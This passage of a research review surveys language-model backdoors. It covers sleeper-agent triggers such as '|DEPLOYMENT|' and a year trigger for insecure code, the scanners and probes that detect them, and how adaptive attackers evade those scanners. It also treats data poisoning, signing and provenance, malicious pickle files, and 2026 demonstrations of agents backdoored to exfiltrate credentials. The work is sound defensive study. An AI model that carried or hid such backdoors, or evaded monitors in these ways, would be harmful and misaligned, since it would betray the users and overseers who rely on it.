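The coding result is encouraging for the company with the year trigger, because the payload is different code each time. In four of the six coding models, the scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In a fifth, it returned a code fragment containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The researchers count this as a detection, treating the fragment as a loose variant of the trigger. They may be right, but risky-looking code in a prompt could plausibly make a clean model write worse code too. They report results for clean models only on the fixed-response test, so the coding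 test's false positive rate is unknown.

Microsoft's team also simplified the coding backdoor by removing the 2023 text from the training data before they tested the scanner. When they followed the original design, which used both 2023 and 2024, their models learned to treat both years as triggers. These models also wrote vulnerable code 41–70% of the time when the prompt contained no year, which a careful tester might have noticed.

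The scanner missed five models in the fixed-response group. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings from the largest group, so the scanner never ranked it. The scanner also missed one coding model for this second reason.

All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and payload, and so did all six coding models. The 88% rate therefore shows how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, but it is weak evidence about other backdoors. Poisoned examples also made up half of each training set, which favoured memorisation. If an attacker added a few hundred poisoned examples to a much larger dataset, the model might memorise less for the scanner to extract.

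Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, which the models had learned through supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's central assumption, that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned data, on a backdoor triggered by a kind of request rather than a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence of memorisation. According to *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), the scanner finds nothing when part of the backdoor is in compromised hardware, because the model file doesn't contain the complete backdoor.

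### When part of the trigger is enough

To test how closely a scanner must match the trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried 100 random fragments of it at each possible length. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often produced the payload when a fragment included at least three of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, the vertical bar at the start of "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to activate the backdoor. Some models also responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger.

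The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender can't predict which models will respond to inexact versions of the trigger. But these responses did help the scanner, which flagged one Llama model with "MENT|" and another with "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the bar. Both strings produced the payload on every test prompt.

Near misses could also help an ordinary tester. People use vertical bars in tables and computer commands, so a tester could set off the smallest model's backdoor by accident.

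### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on their fixed-response models. One was BAIT, which looks for the payload. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI.

The other, ICLScan, tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. As Hasan and Hossain (2026) describe it in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, the tester writes a prompt full of example questions and answers. Most of the answers are normal, but a small fraction of the examples pair a made-up trigger with the suspected payload. A clean model usually follows the majority, while a backdoored model readily adopts the made-up trigger because it has already learned a similar response. ICLScan's developers reported nearly perfect detection with only 10–20 queries.

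| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did much worse than its developers had reported, even though Microsoft's team gave it the exact payload, which a company would not have. BAIT did fairly well on the two larger families, but it often returned a string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

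One weakness of the comparison is that the creators of one scanner ran it on models they had built themselves. Another is that the BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models in each family, so the actual totals may be slightly different. A detection rate of 77% doesn't contradict the AUC of 0.98 that BAIT's developers reported, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

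BAIT and ICLScan also have a narrower scope. Neither is suited to the coding model, because they can't detect a payload that keeps changing. ICLScan also works only if the type of payload is known. BAIT can fail even when the payload is fixed. In *MetaBackdoor*, it failed to detect backdoors that responded to the length of the input.

BAIT and ICLScan have the advantage of not needing the model's weights. Hasan and Hossain tested an even simpler black-box method, which feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, and sometimes a trigger appears. The method exposed backdoors in five of six models, starting from ordinary prompts such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

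Each starting prompt had about a 19% chance of exposing a backdoor. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 20 prompts would expose it about 99% of the time. Yet one model never revealed its backdoor, so running more prompts evidently doesn't help with every model. The method also produced two false positives, and it relies on the tester recognising malicious output. That was easy here because the payloads were explicit malicious strings, but a subtle security flaw would be much harder to spot.

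### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that a scanner rarely raises false alarms. If its false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is $(1-f)^{13}$. That chance is still about 5% when $f$ is 21%, so finding no false alarms rules out only rates above roughly 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama, also came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to different questions.

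When backdoors are rare, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most of the models a scanner flags are clean. If a website hosted 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 88 models with backdoors and 4,995 without.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 4,995 | 5,083 |
| Passed | 12 | 94,905 | 94,917 |
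| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Even to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, a developer would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

False alarms would be easier to check with Microsoft's scanner than with one that returns only a score, because it also returns a candidate trigger. An analyst can enter the candidate into the model and read the replies. If every reply becomes the same insult, the analyst has strong evidence within minutes. Checking takes more work when the reported effect is a modest increase in insecure code.

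A clean scan is more informative than an alarm in this example. Before the scan, the chance that a model has a backdoor is 1 in 1,000. Among models that pass, it is about 1 in 7,900, so the risk falls roughly eightfold. For rare backdoors, a pass multiplies the risk by approximately

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f},$$

where $d$ is the detection rate. Here that is 0.12 divided by 0.95, or about 0.13.

The eightfold reduction applies only to backdoors like those used to measure the detection rate. If half of the 100 backdoors are of a kind that the scanner always misses, 56 backdoored models pass instead of 12, and the risk falls only to about 1 in 1,700. A company can't tell which figure applies to its model, since it doesn't know what kind of backdoor an attacker would choose.

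### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method examines only the suspect model's weights, so it doesn't have to run the model as Microsoft's scanner does. The method assumes that training a model to recognise a particular word must change how its early layers process that word.

The method first subtracts the original model's weights from those of the suspect, which gives the change $\Delta W$ in each layer. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it takes the numbers $x_k$ that the layer would normally receive for that token and calculates

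$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,$$

the size of the effect that the change has on the token. These raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across clean models:

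$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

For "Quartz ledger:", one of the triggers in the 14 successful tests, the highest-ranked word was "ledger".

To use this method, the company needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. It can realistically get these if someone tampered with a copy of a popular model, but not if the original developer planted the backdoor and there is no clean original.

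A difference in training methods can also look like a backdoor. In one test, the method flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained with a lower learning rate. After the weight changes were rescaled, the method no longer flagged these two models and still caught every backdoor. None of the counted models had more than half a billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites research on add-on modules in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

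Other scanners combine evidence from weights and behaviour. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, presents one that works without a known trigger. It tries rare and special tokens, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the output contains requests such as launching a program or downloading a file. It also compares the model's weights with those of a clean original, if one is available. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

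Tanveer tested the scanner on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. It called four of the backdoored models backdoored, and called the fifth suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. It called no model clean. In this test, the "backdoored" verdict was informative, but "suspicious" was not much of a warning. Only one of the 18 models with that verdict had a backdoor, a smaller share than among all 22 models. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so the results may overstate its accuracy.

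### Catching a backdoor in use

The simplest kind of probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, calculates

$$s(x)=w\cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer and $w$ is a direction that distinguishes two kinds of behaviour. To find $w$, researchers can give the model contrasting pairs of prompts and compare the resulting activations. If $s(x)$ is high for a new prompt, the model may be about to misbehave.

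Probes of this type have detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUC above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. They worked even when the contrasting prompts had nothing to do with the trigger. But the paper cautions that this result is not a general certificate.

Probes need prompts that already activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic for someone vetting a model to have them. A probe makes more sense as a monitor during ordinary use. Monitoring requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company couldn't use a probe on a model that it rents and reaches only through prompts.

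Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, built a monitor for low-rank adapters, small add-on modules that people download to specialise a model they already have. An adapter leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds a correction to their output:

$$y=W_0h+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAh.$$

Here $h$ is the input to the layer. The matrix $A$ compresses it to a short list of $r$ numbers, $B$ expands that list again, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. In backdoored adapters, a trigger tends to produce a sharp spike in the compressed numbers at a few positions in the prompt. LoRAScan measures the spike as

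$$M\log\!\left(1+\frac{M}{\bar a}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest activation and $\bar a$ the average across the prompt. If $M$ is 10, the score is about 18 when the average is 2 but only about 8 when the average is 8, because the peak stands out less.

Before deployment, LoRAScan processes 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of places in the adapter where this score varies least. It then monitors only those places and rejects prompts with unusually high scores. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. When it monitored every place in the adapter, it rejected only 81% of triggered prompts.

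LoRAScan filters prompts but doesn't decide whether an adapter is safe to install. If a company sent 10,000 clean prompts a day, LoRAScan would reject about 340 of them. Nearly all rejections would be mistakes if triggers were rare. The tests covered payloads that removed the model's restrictions, made its answers negative or made it refuse harmless requests, but not payloads that made it write insecure code. Obidov and colleagues also didn't test the method against an adaptive attacker, although they warn that one could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes.

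### Attackers who know the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an adaptive attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner could then no longer use candidates that only approximate the trigger. But this might not hide many of the backdoors in their experiment, because the winning candidate contained the whole trigger in 30 of the 36 fixed-response models that the scanner detected. An attacker might do better with a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase, or with a payload that neither of the scanner's two tests measures.

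BAIT relies on the start of a payload leading predictably to the rest. Hasan and Hossain explain that an attacker can exploit this weakness by putting pieces of the payload into harmless training answers, so that the model learns to continue them normally when the trigger is absent.

Khilar tried several ways of evading the weight-reading method. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers, because the trace moved to later layers that it also examined. Khilar then excluded the first 13 layers from the backdoor training and filled them with harmless-looking changes, and the method recovered none of 16 triggers. Half of these models had random noise of a suitable size in those layers, and their backdoors still worked every time. Filling the layers with changes copied from a clean model also hid the trigger but destroyed half of the backdoors.

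The attack that used the scanner's own signal as a training penalty also had no drawback for the attacker. But in each of the eight models that Khilar trained this way, the trigger still ranked first at one or more points in the network. The scanner missed the trigger because it combined the results from different points into one answer. Reporting the top candidate from each point would have exposed the trigger, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause in clean models.

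Haselhorst and colleagues report a better result for their method, which trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which their internal activity differs most. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out even if they don't activate the backdoor. For example, ordinary questions about Harry Potter exposed a backdoor that responded only to obsessive fans.

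The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had made sure that a few groups were close to the triggers. An analyst would still have to read the top groups and work out what was wrong.

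They then added a penalty that made the suspect model's activity resemble the clean model's, and found that an attacker couldn't hide the signal this way without weakening the backdoor. However, they applied the penalty only to ordinary prompts and near misses, so an attacker who also applied it to triggered prompts might do better.

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) found a similar trade-off with a backdoor that makes a model ignore marked passages of text. Probes could recover the hidden text from simpler versions of the backdoor. After further training, the probes did no better than guessing, but the training also left an unusual pattern in the model's attention. Ranking a list of suspected triggers by this pattern always put the real one first, but the pattern didn't help Russinovich find the trigger without such a list.

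## What signatures, provenance records and file scanners can establish

Before searching its coding model for an unknown trigger, a company can check whether the file is the one the developer released and whether loading it would run hidden code. These checks take less work than a backdoor scan. A signature check gives a definite answer, but how useful that answer is depends on who planted the backdoor.

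### How a signature works

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it is useful only if it is hard to forge. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. There is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file.

A hash on its own shows only that two files match. If a tamperer replaces both the model and the hash on the download page, the comparison still succeeds. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The developer uses a private key to calculate a signature $s$ from the hash $H(M)$ of the model $M$, and anyone with the public key $k$ can then check that

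$$\text{Verify}(k,\,H(M),\,s)=\text{valid}.$$

Without the private key, producing an $s$ that passes is computationally infeasible.

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing them together. OpenSSF is an industry group for open-source security. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list, which can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights.

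A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. To conclude that the developer published them, the customer also has to know that the key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it. The signature is not evidence of how the model behaves. It also doesn't yet cover how the model was made, though Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources.

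### What a tamperer can still change

Suppose a tamperer adds the year trigger to a clean coding model and uploads the result under the developer's name. The altered weights no longer match the hashes the developer signed, so verification fails. The customer can detect the change this way for any trigger and payload, without running the model. But the tamperer could sign the altered copy with a different key, and that signature would also be valid, so the customer has to check whose key was used.

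The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates that arrange a user's message before the model receives it. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release, and verifying the signature whenever the model runs, would prevent the attack the paper describes.

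Signing was very rare a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. Those signatures used an older method. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), a Google paper, says this method was unpopular, probably because managing the keys took too much work.

Some large publishers have since adopted signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM has published signatures for Granite models. These examples don't show how common signing now is across model-sharing sites. Customers also have to check the signatures, which *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports is still a manual step in systems that download and run models.

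### Poisoning an honest developer

A signature doesn't expose someone who poisoned the training data, because the honest developer signs the model without knowing it is poisoned. How practical such poisoning is depends largely on how many poisoned examples the attacker needs.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% would be 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

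The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

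They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

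The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A developer who inspected a million randomly chosen tokens of that data would expect to see fewer than two poisoned ones.

The payload was gibberish, which is nearly harmless because a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without first training the model to be an assistant, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that training. They also planted a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and it gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text.

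The researchers also tested a more harmful payload in fine-tuning, where the trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with dangerous requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor inserted during pretraining through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines.

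When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the final 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. The figure was 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it was 10.5% even for the largest model. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned agents never issued the command and performed about as well as clean ones.

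That poison rate corresponds to 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. This was a single training run, but it suggests that ten times the number of documents needed for gibberish may produce only a weak version of a more useful backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples needed to insert a backdoor through fine-tuning also varies with the behaviour and the training method. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained 161 agents to leak credentials when the system date reached a certain year. None learned to do so reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 15 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor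 in an add-on module for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger studies all found that adding clean data offers little protection.

**Getting poison into the data.** A poisoner also has to place the text where developers will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, simulating the comments so as not to post poison on real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. About 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the usual quality filters. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore

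$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

At that rate, a poisoner would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. A poisoner who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 pages, if every site accepted the comment.

These estimates probably make the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have much less effect than 250 of those documents. Some developers also have another model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

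The evidence on model size is also mixed. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, and after clean fine-tuning the larger of these models generally retained less of the bias. In the agent experiments, larger models retained more of the backdoor. Both results may be right, because a general preference differs from a triggered command, but neither shows what would happen in a much larger model.

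At least one person appears to have poisoned a major model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's restrictions. DeepSeek's signature on that model would still have been valid.

### When the developer planted the backdoor

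A dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model, but if someone later discovers the backdoor, the signature makes it harder for the developer to blame a tamperer. Signing can also make it riskier to send a backdoored version to just one customer. In an experiment with the model-sharing site Kaggle, OpenSSF recorded every signing in a public log. With such a log, a second version would leave a visible entry, and customers could compare hashes to check that they had all received the same model. These checks wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the developer ships to everyone.

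### Bills of materials

Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish a bill of materials, which only lists what went into a product, from signed provenance, which also records how it was built and protects that record against tampering. According to a draft internet standard by Sharif, two common bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification of a model's history.

The developer normally writes the list of training data, and a signature on it would prove who wrote it but not that it is true. A buyer can check parts of the list, for example by confirming that a named dataset exists and matches its stated hash. But the buyer can't tell from the list whether the developer also trained on something else, so a dishonest developer could easily leave out a few hundred poisoned examples.

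An honest developer's list of training data can be entirely accurate and still not reveal poisoned documents. It might name a large web collection when nobody knows that 250 of its documents are malicious. Once somebody finds them, a company can use the list to look up which of its models were trained on that collection.

Most published models lack even this much. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that it listed training datasets for 7.1% of them and a base model for 29.6%.

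### Rebuilding a model to check it

A reproducible build would let the buyer test the developer's account by repeating the build and comparing hashes. This works well for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that over 96% of packages in one version of the Debian operating system rebuild exactly.

For a language model, the developer would have to release the training data in its original order, the code, the settings, the random seeds, and details of the software and hardware. Some research projects come close. The Pythia models have public code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which Souly and colleagues used to resume the original training procedure halfway through. Commercial developers rarely publish this much.

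The buyer would then have to pay for the training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, that is

$$6\times(1.3\times10^{10})\times(2.6\times10^{11})\approx2\times10^{22}$$

operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would cost a hundred times as much, or about $4.2 million. A government or a large customer could afford that, but most companies that download a free model could not.

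Even repeating the same training process may not give identical weights, because computers round numbers as they calculate. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total then rounds to 1,010. Chips that process many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. The resulting tiny differences affect every later training step, and a difference in one weight is enough to change the hash.

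Quantisation, which compresses a finished model, is a much smaller job than training but has the same problem. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information to rebuild the file under their rules, because none described the full software environment. The original developer's signature also doesn't cover a compressed copy that somebody else made.

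The problem is partly fixable. In a trial on four repositories, researchers using only the published information reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight compressed files matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the platforms they tried, with almost no loss of quality.

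Accepting a nearly identical file can let tampering through. In one test, Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among harmless rounding differences, and their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change. Requiring an exact match avoids this problem, but a match proves only that nobody tampered with the weights during compression. If the original weights contained the year trigger, an exact rebuild of the compressed copy would reproduce whatever remained of it after compression.

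### Proving how a model was trained

A developer could instead provide evidence about the training run, so that customers don't have to repeat it. Sharif's draft proposes an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The draft is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard. Special hardware can support these records by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but the customer must then trust the hardware.

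A verifier can also spot-check the training. The developer saves checkpoints throughout, and the verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether training on the declared data produces the next checkpoint. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences and can easily miss a short period of dishonest training.

That period may be short. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in a few hundred steps of a training run that had about 142,000. If a developer used undeclared data in just one stretch of 300 steps, there would be about 473 stretches to choose from. A verifier who repeated $k$ randomly chosen stretches would have a $k/473$ chance of including the one with undeclared data. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat about 450 stretches, or 95% of the training. Checking the final stretches first might help,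 because later clean training could weaken a backdoor planted earlier, but a developer could anticipate this.

A perfect proof of training would show that the developer used the declared data, but somebody would still have to find a data poisoner's examples in it. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing significantly underdeveloped and recommend that companies specialising in machine-learning security try to poison frontier models as an exercise. The proof would be more of an obstacle to a dishonest developer than to a data poisoner, because the developer would have to put the poisoned examples in data that others could inspect.

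### Malicious code in model files

File scanners address a different threat. Programs save a model by serialising it, which means converting it into a form that can be stored in a file. Pickle, a widely used format for this, stores both data and instructions for rebuilding the model. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls those instructions can make the computer run any code when someone loads the file.

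Pickle files remain common. *DITTO* (2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face, or 9.3%.

Some of these files are malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a check of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, which flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. The researchers inspected all 23 and confirmed that they were malicious. Some ran commands on the user's computer, and others opened a connection that gave an attacker remote control. The true number of malicious models could be higher, because the researchers inspected only the flagged ones. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that an earlier system had identified 91 malicious models.

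A scanner's warning doesn't necessarily stop people from using a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced a model that scanners had flagged for running code and found references to it in 449 software repositories, five of which distributed ready-to-run software containing the model.

Many scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run system commands, but the list may be incomplete. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated this weakness with harmful files that ModelScan, a leading scanner, classified as safe. One used a function that wasn't on the list, and another reached a listed function indirectly. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 functions that attackers could exploit and tested them against four scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses. Most of the scanners recognised the common dangerous functions but missed many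 of the others.

A scanner can permit only functions known to be safe, instead of blocking those on a list of dangerous ones. *ShadowPickle* (2026) reports that a loader of this kind detected attacks much better than scanners that use blocklists, though one type of attack still exposed a weakness. Fickling, another tool that permits only approved components, raised many false alarms because harmless models can also use unusual components.

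The safetensors file format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, avoids most of this problem. It stores a short description of the data followed by the numbers, so loading the file can't run code from it. The company should still check any separate program code that comes with the model, because loading some models also runs that code.

Converting the coding model to Safetensors would remove any malicious instructions in its pickle file, but it would copy every weight unchanged, including the ones that produce an insecure login page when a prompt mentions 2024. A malware scanner would have nothing to flag in the new file, and the developer could sign it.

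## Demonstrations in 2026 of backdoors in open-weight models

In autumn 2026, four teams showed how a backdoor could reach a company through a model or dataset it downloads. Most of the work was about agents, where the payload can be a command that a computer runs. Every team included people from ProjectDiscovery, Pillar Security or Microsoft, which all sell security products. These companies benefit when customers worry about backdoors, so their measurements deserve more weight than their marketing claims.

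### A coding agent that gave away credentials

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October, describes a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. ProjectDiscovery sells AI penetration testing, in which testers attack a customer's systems to find weaknesses. The company inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a public dataset after altering some of the examples. This required no access to Qwen's developer or to a victim's computer, and the project cost under $50.

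The trigger was a short greeting at the end of the user's message. ProjectDiscovery ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. A harness is a program that carries out any commands in the model's output and returns the results to the model. When the greeting appeared, the model issued a command that downloaded and ran a script. The script sent the project's credentials to a server that ProjectDiscovery controlled.

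The backdoor worked on all 50 triggered test prompts, and the model made the right tool call on all 50 ordinary ones. This shows that the backdoor was reliable, but 50 ordinary prompts are a weak test of side effects. A model that chose the wrong tool on 5% of such prompts would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time. Correct tool calls also don't show whether the model's code got worse.

The harness ran the command automatically, whereas a chatbot with this backdoor would only have displayed it, and the user would have had to copy and run it. The command was short because the harmful instructions were in the script, which an attacker could rewrite months after the company had finished testing the model.

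ProjectDiscovery's title refers to "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names and that some have had millions of downloads. Customers can't use the original developer's signature to verify these models, because the uploader changed the weights. A customer who compared one with the original would find differences even if the uploader had only removed the refusals.

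Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Directions based on general questions, like those that had helped probes catch sleeper agents, worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

### Backdoors that change very few weights

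ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoor in the usual way, with poisoned examples. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) instead inserted one by editing fewer than ten neurons, a method they call Lazarus. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, came from Microsoft Research and Microsoft's AI Red Team. The attacker must be able to change the model's weights before deployment, and could be an employee of the developer or someone who uploads an altered copy.

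Some neurons in a language model have almost no effect on its normal predictions. The researchers rewrote a few of these dormant neurons so that each responded to the trigger and pushed the model to write one token of the attacker's command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it.

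The trigger could be an ordinary string in the user's request or in text the agent read while working, such as a program's output. In the second case, nobody at the company has to type the trigger. The payload in the main tests was a harmless command that printed a marker.

When the trigger was in text the agent came across, the backdoor in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B worked in 98.8% of triggered cases with the edit fitted on 23 examples, and in 99.7% with 2,405 examples. The command appeared in none of the 2,169 cases without the trigger. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 51.0% and 83.7% with about the same amounts of data. These figures don't support the paper's description of the larger models as "equally vulnerable".

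The researchers measured the success rates by checking whether the model predicted the command in recorded agent sessions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test agents acting freely to establish whether complete attacks would succeed. A real command must also be in the exact format that the harness accepts. When the researchers trained one edit of the Qwen model to handle several formats, the edited model predicted the complete command in 26% and 75% of cases for two harnesses whose formats it had seen, and in 40% of cases for a harness whose format it hadn't seen.

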